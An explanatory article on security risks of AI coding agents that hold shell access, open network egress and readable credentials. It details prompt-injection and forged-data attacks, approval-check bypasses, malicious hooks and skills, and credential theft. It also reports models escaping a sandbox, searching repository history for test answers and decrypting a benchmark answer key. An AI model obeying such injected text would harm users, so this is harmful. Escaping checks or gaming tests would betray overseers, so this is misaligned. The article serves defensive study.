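# AI agents with code execution, open network access and credentials: why the combination is treated as exploitable by design

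## Agents that run code, and what remote code execution means

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and sends back the results as text until the model produces a final answer. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are the most familiar example. A developer asks for a bug fix, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. Some organisations also run agents unattended, for instance in continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that build, test or publish software when a repository changes.

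An AI agent that runs code can usually choose which programs to run. Often it can also connect to any address on the internet, and often it runs alongside credentials, which are keys, tokens or passwords that give whoever holds them access to a service. Some security engineers argue that anyone who combines these three should presume the result is exploitable, even before anyone has found a bug in it. This is an unusual claim, because "exploitable" normally means that someone can point to a defect. The argument depends on fairly ordinary details of how an agent runs a command.

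### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one OpenAI built for Codex. The harness first gathers the material for a prompt: standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a note on the current directory and shell, and the user's message. OpenAI's server turns the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens in reply, which are converted back to text. The reply is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. For a tool call, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can set off hundreds of these rounds.

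In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to visitors. The model requests a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the README's text to the prompt, after the user's request and the model's tool call, so whoever wrote the README has written part of the model's input.

The model cannot execute anything itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's hosted version of the loop, the model proposes a command, and a separate service forwards it to a container and streams the output back. All of an agent's power over a machine therefore comes from its harness and its environment (the machine, container or virtual machine in which its code runs), and engineers can reduce that power by restricting either one.

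Tools differ enormously in how much they let an agent do. Bolin's example prompt includes a weather tool that accepts only a latitude and a longitude, so an attacker who fully controlled the model's calls to it could only look up the weather in other places. The shell tool in the same list accepts any command. Xu and colleagues say their shell tool can search files, send requests to other services, start a web server or run programs in languages that OpenAI's older Python-only tool could not handle. A code tool is one that lets the agent run shell commands or programs of its own choosing, and nobody can list in advance everything such a tool might do.

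### What a command inherits

When a harness runs a shell command, the operating system starts a new process as a child of an existing one, and the child inherits most of what its parent had.

A command that the model requests runs with the user rights of the harness that starts it. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, which the system checks when a process tries to open a file. (In that title, "credentials" refers to these IDs, not to API keys.) If the account that runs the harness can read a file, so can every command the model requests, unless another restriction prevents it.

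The child process also gets a copy of all the parent's environment variables, as the Linux manual's *environ(7)* specifies. These are "name=value" strings that programs use for configuration. Operators very often put secret keys there, because it is the easiest way to get a key to a program without writing it into the code. Network access belongs to the machine or container as a whole, so a command started inside can connect to whatever that machine or container can.

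The command receives all of this access without anyone granting it item by item. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) calls this "ambient authority", an older security term for authority that a program has because of where it runs. Goel also built a small agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with five tools and ran it ten times in a scenario where secrets were stored in the environment variables. All ten runs ended in unsafe behaviour. Ten runs of a scenario designed to expose the problem are weak evidence of how often it occurs in real deployments, but the mechanism needs little statistical support because the operating system copies the variables to the command as a matter of course.

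A harness can limit which environment variables its commands inherit, if its makers built in that control. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* documents a Codex setting that controls which variables reach the commands a model proposes, with a filter for names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes a similar switch in Claude Code. When the switch is on, the parent process keeps its keys, but the commands it starts receive an environment without any credential that Claude Code recognises. On Linux, the switch also runs the commands in a separate process namespace, because Linux exposes information about running processes as files, and a command could otherwise read the parent's variables from them.

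A sandbox is an enforced boundary on what code can read, write and connect to. In the May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the default rules let a sandboxed command write only to the working directory but read the rest of the computer, apart from certain denied directories. A command cannot escape these limits by starting another program, because the new program inherits them. But the limits apply only to shell commands and the programs they start. Codex has the same gap. Its sandbox covers the shell tool that ships with it, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

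### Remote code execution before agents

Remote code execution (RCE) is an outsider's ability to run commands of their choice on a machine they do not control. Security engineers rank it among the worst things that can happen to a server because the outsider's command inherits the server's user rights, environment variables, access to files and network position.

Before agents, remote code execution required a flaw in the software. Suppose a website resizes photographs by pasting the name of the uploaded file into a shell command. A visitor uploads a file whose name contains shell punctuation followed by a second command, and the server runs both commands. This is unsafe input handling, in which the server runs text that the programmer meant as data. Other flaws, such as errors in how a program manages memory, can have the same result. In each case, the programmer never meant visitors to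 run commands. Once someone reports the flaw, the maintainers correct the code, and users remove the flaw from their systems by installing the correction.

PandasAI is a software library that turns plain-language questions about data into Python code and runs the code. Its maintainers had added filters to keep the generated code harmless. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, engineers who attack systems to test them, got past the filters by calling dangerous functions through libraries that the trusted libraries had themselves imported. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2024-12366. An outside researcher had first reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, the maintainers released mitigations in July, and in November NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that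 got past them. NVIDIA then advised running generated code inside a sandbox instead of relying on filters.

PandasAI's filters were meant to ensure that only safe code would run, and the catalogue entry records a way around them. An agent with an unrestricted shell is designed to run arbitrary code, so its doing so is not a bug. The agent is a convenience as long as its owner chooses the code, directly or through a model that follows the owner's wishes. But if text from a stranger can determine the command, the stranger has remote code execution, even with every component working as its makers intended. Goel's threat model assumes that the virtual machines, interfaces and workflows all operate correctly and that the agent is "benign but fallible", and he still finds that credentials can be stolen.

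Security researchers use the term "remote code execution" for attacks on agents as well as for exploits of unsafe input handling. Exploiting unsafe input handling gives the same result nearly every time, whereas an attack on an agent can fail because the model may not follow the attacker's instructions, but a successful attacker gains the same access either way. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports remote code execution in a commercial assistant that analyses issues, the public bug reports and requests attached to a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. The attacker needed no rights beyond viewing the code and opening an issue. Once a repository owner tagged the issue for analysis, the assistant ran the attacker's commands on the platform that hosted it. From there, the IBM team opened a connection back to their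 own server and found that the container could reach cloud storage holding copies of other customers' repositories.

That attack still included a flaw of the old kind. The assistant's terminal tool accepted only commands on an allowlist and refused all others, so the team had to find permitted utilities that can launch other programs. A general-purpose shell tool has no allowlist, so an attack on one doesn't need this step.

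### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. According to Eykholt and colleagues, it is possible because a model typically receives its operator's instructions combined with untrusted outside input. The injection is direct when the attacker's text arrives as the user's own message, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, a source file or the output of a tool.

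An honest user can deliver the malicious text in a "direct" attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. Most of the prompt read like routine task instructions, but one step asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. That figure comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't generalise far, but Anthropic's explanation applies more widely. Defences inside the model depend on what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for exactly this. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

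A language model has no separate channel for data, so it cannot strictly separate instructions from the other text it receives. Databases solved a similar problem decades ago. A program can send its command in one part of a message and a visitor's values in another, and the database never executes the values as commands. Codex does label its messages with roles, and Bolin gives their order of priority as system, developer, user, assistant. But he says a role indicates "how much weight the associated content should have", which is a matter of degree. The labelled messages and the tool outputs all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and any earlier token can influence the next one the model produces. Training can teach a model to give little weight to orders that turn up inside a file, but nothing in the loop makes it impossible for those orders to affect the output.

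The boundary between data and instructions is also blurry in itself. Suppose a stranger writes in a public issue, "Version 2.3 of the parser crashes on empty files, please move to 2.4." This is both data about a bug and an instruction, and an agent whose job is to handle issues is supposed to act on it.

### Where harm can come from

Outside attackers and users are among the sources of harm that Anthropic plans for. Attackers can reach an agent through prompt injection or through conventional attacks on the harness or the network equipment around it. Users can be malicious, careless or deceived. A careless user might ask the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they don't understand. The employee in the exercise was deceived, and that case involves both sources because an attacker wrote the text and a user supplied it.

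The remaining source is the agent itself, when it does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. In one case, a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic believes more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding unanticipated ways around restrictions. Another of Goel's scenarios shows a milder, everyday version, in which the agent used the shell in four out of ten runs even though reading and writing files would have been enough for the task.

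Most of the argument about exploitability concerns outside attackers, but the same environment also exposes any key the agent's code can read to a phished employee or a model that goes beyond its task. An operator who trusts every text the agent will see has therefore dealt with only part of the problem.

### An example deployment

As a running example, suppose a small team maintains a popular open-source library and is tired of updating its dependencies, the outside packages its code relies on. The team sets up an agent in CI to do it. Whenever someone opens or comments on a public issue, a job starts the agent, which reads the issue. If the issue concerns an outdated or broken dependency, the agent changes the version number, installs the new package, runs the tests, pushes the change to the repository and publishes a new release.

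The agent has an unrestricted shell, since installing and testing software takes a great variety of commands. The job may connect to any address, because packages come from many hosts and the maintainers didn't want to keep a list. Three credentials sit in the job's environment variables, and every command the agent runs inherits them:

- a model API key, with which the harness pays for its calls to the language model;
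- a repository token, which allows changes to the project's code;
- a package-publishing token, which allows anyone who holds it to release new versions under the project's name.

The combined configuration is a code tool, open egress and readable credentials in one environment. Egress is outbound network traffic from the environment, and it is open when any destination is permitted. A credential is readable if code that the agent runs can obtain its value by any means, whether from a variable, a file or another process. "In one environment" means that a single running command has access to all three at once. An agent does not meet the definition if its shell runs in a container without keys while a separate service outside holds them, or if its traffic can reach only a fixed list of hosts.

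The definition doesn't include exposure to hostile text, so an agent could have the combined configuration and read only its owner's files. The maintainers' agent, however, reads public issues, which anyone with a free account can open.

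## How text from a stranger becomes a command

An issue on the maintainers' tracker is only text, and several things have to happen before any of it runs on their machine. Researchers have documented five ways a stranger can make that happen. The stranger can persuade the agent to run a command, or get harmful arguments into a command that needs no approval. They can plant a configuration file that the harness applies at startup, put code in a package or add-on that the agent installs, or exploit an ordinary bug in the software behind the model. Some routes require the model to make a mistake, and others don't involve the model.

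### Where hostile text gets in

The maintainers know that their agent reads issues, but they may not know what else it reads. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, four of them extensions for the editor VS Code and four with their own editors. The team intercepted the prompts that the agents sent to their models, which showed what outside text the prompts contained. They withheld the products' names because disclosure to the vendors was still under way.

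All eight agents took in text from rule files, which sit in a project and hold standing instructions for the agent. All eight also took in the descriptions of external tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The other entry points varied:

| Agent | Contents of files | Names of files and folders | Built-in web tools | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
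| A1 | When the user opens a file | Always | Search, page fetching, browser, Git issues | Tools from editor extensions |
| A2 | When the user opens a file | When the agent lists a folder | Search, Git issues | |
| A3 | When the agent reads a file | Always | Browser | |
| A4 | When the user opens a file | When the agent lists a folder | Search, page fetching, browser | |
| A5 | When the agent reads a file | When the agent lists a folder | Search, page fetching | |
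| A6 | When the agent reads a file | When the agent lists a folder | None | |
| A7 | When the agent reads a file | When the agent lists a folder | Page fetching | Saved memory |
| A8 | When the agent reads a file | Always | Browser | |

File names are the least obvious entry point. An attacker who controls an outside module used by the project can put instructions in a file name. Three of the agents included a listing of the whole project in the prompt by default, so the model received the name even if nobody opened the file.

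In five of the eight agents, under default settings, Lee and colleagues ran commands of their choice without the user's approval. In four, they could copy out files from anywhere on the computer. They tested versions from 2025, so these counts may not hold for current versions. The entry points will probably last longer, since a coding agent that couldn't read files or web pages would be of little use.

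### Following a stranger's suggestion

The simplest attack is a comment that recommends a command. A developer might guard against it by telling the agent to apply only fixes that a maintainer has suggested. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that this generally works in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which refused commands from unknown users. They then got all three to run an unknown user's command by forging the information about who wrote it.

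An attacker posts a comment on a public issue. Part of it is formatted like a second comment, as GitHub's tools would pass it to an agent, with an author's name, a maintainer's role and a command that supposedly fixes the problem. Later, a developer asks the agent to apply the maintainer's fix. The tool fetches the issue and correctly returns a single comment by an unknown user. The model interprets it as two comments, the second from a maintainer, and requests to run the command. The harness shows the developer an approval prompt with the model's reasoning, which includes the false claim that a maintainer recommended the command. If the developer approves, the attacker's command runs on the developer's computer.

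An ordinary parser wouldn't make this mistake, because the tool marks any quotation mark inside a comment as plain text and the parser follows that marking strictly. A language model only estimates where one comment stops and the next begins, and Choi and colleagues found that it often treated even malformed separators as real. On data in the common JSON format, the forgery succeeded between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time across six models.

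The paper also defines the difference from better-known injections formally. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data (such as an author's name supplied by GitHub), $D_U$ the untrusted data (such as the text of a comment) and $D_A$ the attacker's text, with $\|$ meaning that one text is embedded in another. When attackers inject an instruction, the model responds roughly as if their text were part of the instructions:

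$$LLM(I,(D_T,\; D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A,\;(D_T, D_U))$$

In agent data injection, it responds as if their text were part of the trusted data:

$$LLM(I,(D_T,\; D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I,\;(D_T \| D_A,\; D_U))$$

The agent is still doing the user's task, applying what looks like a maintainer's fix, so a defence that searches for foreign instructions finds none. Against state-of-the-art defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and forged data up to 50%.

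Choi and colleagues also forged the record of an agent's own actions. The attacker submits a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code, that contains malicious code. Its description imitates a finished tool call in which the agent fetched the change and found it harmless. When asked to review and merge the request, the model treats this text as a record of its own check, and the agent merges the change without fetching it. The attack worked on all three products. The malicious code runs later, when the next test job or user runs the project.

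The attack doesn't require a bug in the usual sense. The tools return accurate data, and the harness carries out a command that its user approved. The attacker needs to know the data format, but anyone can look it up because GitHub's tools are open source.

The misleading text can also arrive through a tool. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still loads a poisoned README into the prompt, because the people who audited the connector did not audit the files it would fetch. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker supplies the tool. The attacker writes the tool's description to make the agent call it, even when the user has asked for something unrelated, and puts an instruction to run a command in the tool's output. Xie and colleagues split the attack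 this way because models gave more weight to instructions in a tool's output than to those in its description. They achieved remote code execution on all six agents they tested (Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae), with every model they paired with them. But the attack requires much more of the user than having the agent read a public issue, because the user must first connect the attacker's tool.

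### Harmful arguments to a harmless command

Many harnesses ask the user to approve commands but, to avoid constant interruptions, let some programs run without approval, typically ones that search files or display a project's history. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in October 2025, describes how the firm got past such checks in three popular agents, using a single prompt each time. The firm withheld the agents' names because disclosure was still under way. It typed its prompts directly, but reports that the same text works from a code comment, a repository or a log.

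One product let the agent run the Go programming language's test command without approval. That command has an option for running the tests through another program. The prompt described using this option as the team's usual practice and named a shell as the other program. The shell then downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server, even though neither the shell nor the download tool was on the approved list.

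Another product had stricter safeguards, filtering out the options best known for launching programs and prompting the user before creating files. Trail of Bits found two approved programs whose options the product didn't restrict. One, part of the version-control system Git, could save its output to a file. The other, a search tool, could pass files through any specified program before searching them. The agent used the first to write a script and the second to run it.

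The remaining product gave the model a search tool instead of direct access to commands, and the harness built the command from the model's search term. When the term looked like an option, the search program treated it as one and ran a Python file that the agent had just created. A simple fix is for the harness to put a separator before the model's text, because most command-line programs treat everything after that separator as data.

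Filtering by name fails because the harness checks a command only once, when it starts the program. That program can then start others with the same access, and these aren't checked against the harness's list. Public catalogues describe hundreds of legitimate programs that attackers can misuse in this and similar ways, and the IBM team's attack on the GitHub issue assistant depended on the same weakness. An operating-system sandbox avoids this problem because child processes inherit its limits.

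A coding agent that can write files and run tests without approval can run any code at all, because a test is itself a program. Filtering the options of the test command doesn't prevent this, however strict the filter is. Letting the agent run build tools or language interpreters without approval has the same effect, since their purpose is to run code that someone else wrote.

Some approval checks fail before a permitted program starts another. Lee and colleagues found that one agent's harness looked for a permitted command's name anywhere in the line, so an attacker could put the name in a comment, which the shell ignores, and run a different command. Other harnesses missed line breaks or punctuation that start a second command. One product stored its approval setting in a project file that the agent could edit freely, so a hostile web page could include instructions to turn approval off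 and then run a command.

### Configuration that runs before anyone agrees

A project can contain settings for the agents that work on it, and some settings specify commands. In Claude Code, for example, a hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in its work. Such settings are dangerous in a stranger's project, so when a user opens a folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it.

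Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, an attacker commits a settings file with a hook to a repository. A developer downloads the repository to review a pull request and starts Claude Code in its folder. During startup, the harness reads the project's settings and runs the hook before it asks whether the developer trusts the folder. The harness runs the hook without involving the model, so neither the developer nor the model can refuse.

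Anthropic fixed all three cases by making the harness wait for the user's answer to the trust question before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes two related flaws that Check Point Research found in Claude Code. CVE-2025-59536 let hooks run before the trust question. CVE-2026-21852 let a project's settings redirect the harness's own traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server.

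Gemini CLI had a similar flaw. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April 2026. When Gemini CLI ran in headless mode, meaning without a person at the keyboard, it trusted whatever folder it was in without asking, so it loaded configuration and environment variables from that folder. CI jobs run in headless mode, and some of them review pull requests from strangers. An attacker could submit a pull request containing a crafted settings file, and their code would run after the job fetched it.

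Several reports claimed that this happened before the agent's sandbox had started. The claim came from Novee Security, one of two firms that Google credits with discovering the flaw, and The Hacker News (2026) quoted it before the flaw had a CVE number. Google's advisory doesn't mention a sandbox, but Google later confirmed the claim in a CVE record. Google Cloud assigned CVE-2026-12537 and published it on 24 June, according to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026). The description, which also appears in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), places the fault in the program that launches the container and specifies "pre-sandbox host-level code execution". The sandbox would not have protected an operator, because the attacker's code ran outside it.

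The April advisory also covers a fault missing from the CVE description. In the mode that skips approvals, Gemini CLI ignored detailed restrictions on its shell tool, so an operator who had permitted a single harmless command had permitted all of them. To exploit this, an attacker had to mislead the model, for example with a GitHub issue. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that Pillar Security, the other firm credited, demonstrated such an attack on 20 April.

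Version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI fixes both faults. The harness now enforces the restrictions and loads a project's settings in headless mode only if the operator has declared the folder trusted. But many CI jobs need those settings, so their operators will declare the folder trusted. Google advises anyone whose job handles strangers' content to harden the job before setting the variable that grants trust. After the update, the job's safety depends on how well they harden it.

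### Code that arrives in a package or a skill

Software packages often contain scripts, supplied by the package's author, that run during installation, for instance to compile a component. Package managers such as npm, the standard one for JavaScript, can run these scripts. When an agent installs a package, the model receives the installer's output along with the command it requested, but not the contents of the script unless it requests them separately.

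The maintainers' agent is especially exposed here because its job is to install packages. A stranger opens an issue saying that a dependency is broken and recommends a replacement that they control. The agent installs the replacement, and its installation script runs with all three of the job's credentials in its environment. Disabling installation scripts would offer only limited protection, because the agent next runs the tests, which load the new package and run its code.

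Agent skills raise the same problem in a newer form. A skill is a folder containing plain-language instructions for a particular task and, optionally, scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and products including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex have since adopted it. According to Li and colleagues, an agent loads a skill in stages. The name and description of every installed skill go into the prompt at startup, and the full instructions follow when the model judges that the skill suits the user's request. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it through the shell and only the output enters the prompt, so even a model that would have recognised the script as malicious doesn't see its code.

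In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, which locks files for extortion, and returned harmless output to the agent. The user had approved the skill once. In the products that Li and colleagues describe, one approval covers all later sessions and any changes to the skill, so an author can publish a harmless skill and replace it after people have installed it.

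Reading every script before installation wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can introduce malicious code after the review. A script may name a package it needs without fixing the version, so the attacker can later publish a malicious version. The instructions may also tell the agent to fetch code from a web address where the attacker can change the content at any time.

Criminals already use this route at scale. In February 2026, one campaign placed at least 1,184 malicious skills in a large community marketplace. Another ran through July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations, though that count doesn't show how many victims lost anything. It collected access keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' computers and CI machines, the same kinds of secret that the example deployment holds. The hosting platforms removed the second campaign's listings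 within twelve hours of notification, but copies survived on other sites and on the machines of everyone who had installed them.

### Ordinary flaws that the model's output can reach

Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that connects a model to tools. If the framework handles the model's output unsafely, an attacker can exploit the framework much as they would an insecure website, except that the attacker's text passes through the model before it reaches the flaw.

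In a May 2026 post, Microsoft (2026) described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework. To demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, its researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework pasted the city into a line of Python code and ran that line to filter the list of hotels. The attack prompt made the model supply a "city" that ended the quoted text early and continued with the attacker's code. This one prompt was enough to start a program on the computer running the agent.

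The framework's developers had expected such attempts, so they rejected code containing any of a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions before executing the line. Microsoft's researchers reached the same capabilities through names that weren't on the list, much as NVIDIA's red team had got around the filters in PandasAI. The repaired version, 1.39.4, accepts only a short list of harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic.

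CVE-2026-25592 let an attacker escape a sandbox without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox itself. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's code in an isolated cloud container, while helper functions on the user's machine copy files in and out. A developer had accidentally labelled the download function as a tool for the model, and the function accepted any destination. An attacker could therefore use an injected prompt to make the agent write a malicious script in the container and download it to the Windows Startup folder, where it would run the next time the user signed in. Microsoft removed the label and added a check on the destination in version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition.

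The hotel agent is important because it had no tool for running code. Its only tool searched a list, so a reviewer would reasonably have classed it as low risk. Microsoft concludes that developers must treat every tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

A later post by Microsoft (2026), from June, describes a fault in AutoGen Studio, another agent framework, that could let a web page visited by a browsing agent reach a privileged service on the same computer. Such services often accept any connection from their own machine, on the assumption that outsiders can't make one, but an agent that browses the web brings outsiders' content onto the machine. The developers fixed the fault before the affected component appeared in any release on PyPI, the main source of Python packages, so people who installed from there were never exposed.

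### What a patch can close

The routes differ in whether they depend on a software bug, and so in how much an update can do about them.

| Route | Must the attacker's text mislead the model? | Does it need a software bug? | What can a patch do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's suggestion | Yes | No | Make some forgeries harder |
| Harmful arguments | Yes | Yes, a gap in the approval check | Close known gaps, but not make a program that runs other code safe |
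| Project configuration | No | Yes | Close the route, unless the operator trusts a hostile folder |
| Package or skill script | Only if text has to steer the installation | No | Nothing, though a marketplace can remove a known malicious item |
| Flaw in a framework | Yes, or at least make it pass the text on | Yes | Close the route |

Technical fixes can be of limited use against forgeries, which don't rely on a bug. Choi and colleagues also attacked browsing agents with a product review that looked like a button on the page and carried the label of the real "Buy Now" button. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave page elements random labels that the attacker couldn't predict. But random labels help only with certain data formats. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports, but that doesn't mean they have a fix.

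Vendors and researchers also disagree about what counts as a bug. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors, who had fixed two of them under CVE numbers by the time the study appeared. The vendors declined to fix some others because they considered the behaviour intended. Their security policies mostly exclude attacks that begin with a user action, which in these cases was searching the web or downloading a repository. Lee and colleagues reply that developers do both all the time. The vendors are right that the software worked as designed, but the user's machine still runs a stranger's command, and no update is coming to prevent it.

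The maintainers in the example could install every update on the day it appears and still be open to attack. Because the agent has an unrestricted shell, an attacker only has to write an issue whose instructions the agent follows, or publish a package that it installs.

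## Credentials that the agent's code can read

An attacker who gets a command to run on the maintainers' CI machine controls a computer that will be gone within hours. The three credentials in its environment are far more useful to the attacker, because they give access to the project's code, its published releases and its account with a model provider, all of which outlast the job. The damage depends mostly on which credentials the command can read or use and how long they keep working.

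### Where the keys are

Environment variables are the best-known place for credentials, but an agent's commands can also read them from files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists those usually found on a developer's machine: cloud credentials in a hidden folder of the home directory, tokens in ".env" files, and SSH keys, which give access to other computers. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which proposes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell startup files, in workspace ".env" files and in configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

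Configuration files for MCP tools are a newer place where credentials are exposed. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, partly blames popular setup guides with instructions to paste the key straight into the file.

An operator can save a secret in a CI service's settings, and the service passes it to each job that needs it, often as an environment variable. A job that downloads a private repository may also put its access token in the address of the git remote, the server copy that the local copy syncs with. Git saves that address as plain text in the repository's folder, so later commands can read the token.

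A command run on a rented cloud machine may be able to get keys that nobody stored there. The operator gives the machine a role (a set of permissions), and any program on the machine can request temporary keys to that role from the provider's metadata service. The service has a fixed internal address, which is the same across most cloud providers, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API Mappings*. Programs don't need a password, because the service treats being on the machine as sufficient proof. PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* (2023) quotes Amazon's warning that "potentially any software running on the instance" can view this data, and says the keys also work when copied to a computer outside Amazon's cloud.

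AWS, Amazon's cloud division, later added a second version of the service that requires a program to open a session before requesting anything. AWS presents this as protection against several kinds of vulnerability that outsiders could use to reach the service, and it helps when an outsider can only trick a web proxy on the machine into forwarding a simple request. But an agent's shell command runs on the machine, so it can open a session as easily as any other program there.

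### How often secrets are exposed

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues sampled 17,022 agent skills, a random tenth of a large marketplace, and looked for any that exposed credentials to a recipient or channel that the skill's stated purpose didn't require. They searched the code and instructions and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in Claude Code with fake keys, three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in something the skill would read. Three reviewers then checked the suspicious cases.

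Confirmed leaks occurred in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written. More than half of the carelessly written ones (237) leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs but leaked a key at least once when attacked. The 3.1% is a share of all skills on offer, and the rate among popular skills may be higher or lower. An agent with twenty skills picked at random would have about a 46% chance of including at least one that leaks.

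The best evidence about the machines themselves comes from Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through hundreds of npm packages in November 2025 and posted the secrets it stole in public repositories. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 machines. About 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets each, and 59% were CI machines. The worm didn't select machines that ran agents, but the maintainers' agent runs on this kind of machine and routinely installs npm-style packages.

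### Hidden from the prompt, readable by the code

Keeping a key out of the prompt doesn't protect it from code the agent runs. If the key is in an environment variable, the model can write a command that refers to the variable by name, and the shell fills in the value when the command runs. The command can then send the key elsewhere or log in with it. The key's characters never appear in anything the model reads or writes, so a filter on the model's output would have no key to detect.

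Keeping keys out of the prompt is still worthwhile for other reasons. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key that a user pastes into a chat can be copied into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, most of which are meant to retain what they receive.

A key in the environment can also end up in the model's prompt. Of the issues that Chen and colleagues found in careless skills, 73.5% involved a program printing or otherwise displaying a secret, usually because a developer had left in debugging code. On an ordinary computer the secret would appear in a terminal window, but an agent's harness adds the program's output to the prompt, where an attacker can use hostile text to try to make the model repeat it. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token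 and the refresh token that obtains new ones.

Removing secrets from the environment works better than hiding them from the model. When Goel repeated his ten-run test with the secrets removed, the agent leaked none and still completed the task every time, so it did not need them for the task.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is the power a program has because of where it runs. When a program relies on it, the system checks which account or machine is involved but not whose purpose the action serves. Someone can therefore trick the program into using its power for them, a problem known as the confused deputy. The name comes from Norm Hardy, who in 1988 described a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the billing records. A user who had no access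 to the billing file named it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies the same analysis to coding agents. The harness uses the user's privileges on the files and commands that the model names. In the paper's example, a developer asks an agent to fix failing tests. An attacker has tampered with a test file so that it prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the new value must go into a certain source file. The agent makes the edit. Because the attacker supplied the new key, they can forge login tokens for the application once the developer commits the change.

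### Stealing a key and using it in place

In that example, the attacker exploits the agent's permission to edit code, without needing to copy any secret off the machine.

Most credentials that agents hold are bearer credentials, which give access to whoever presents them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a service that receives a static API key can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised machine or an injected call. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) observes that an agent holding such a key can both use and reveal it, and the two abilities lead to different attacks.

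An attacker who copies the key can use it from their own computer. They can wait until the job has finished, try things repeatedly, and sell the key. The owner can stop them only by revoking it or letting it expire. But the attacker first has to get the key out of the environment, usually over the network.

An attacker can misuse a key in place, without copying it, by having the agent's own code use it. The attacker then loses access to the key when the job ends, but the misuse may be harder to spot because the service's records show the expected machine using the expected key. Not having a copy limits the attacker a lot with the maintainers' model API key, since they can run up charges only while the job lasts. It matters less with the publishing token, because a single use is enough to release a malicious version to everyone who depends on the library.

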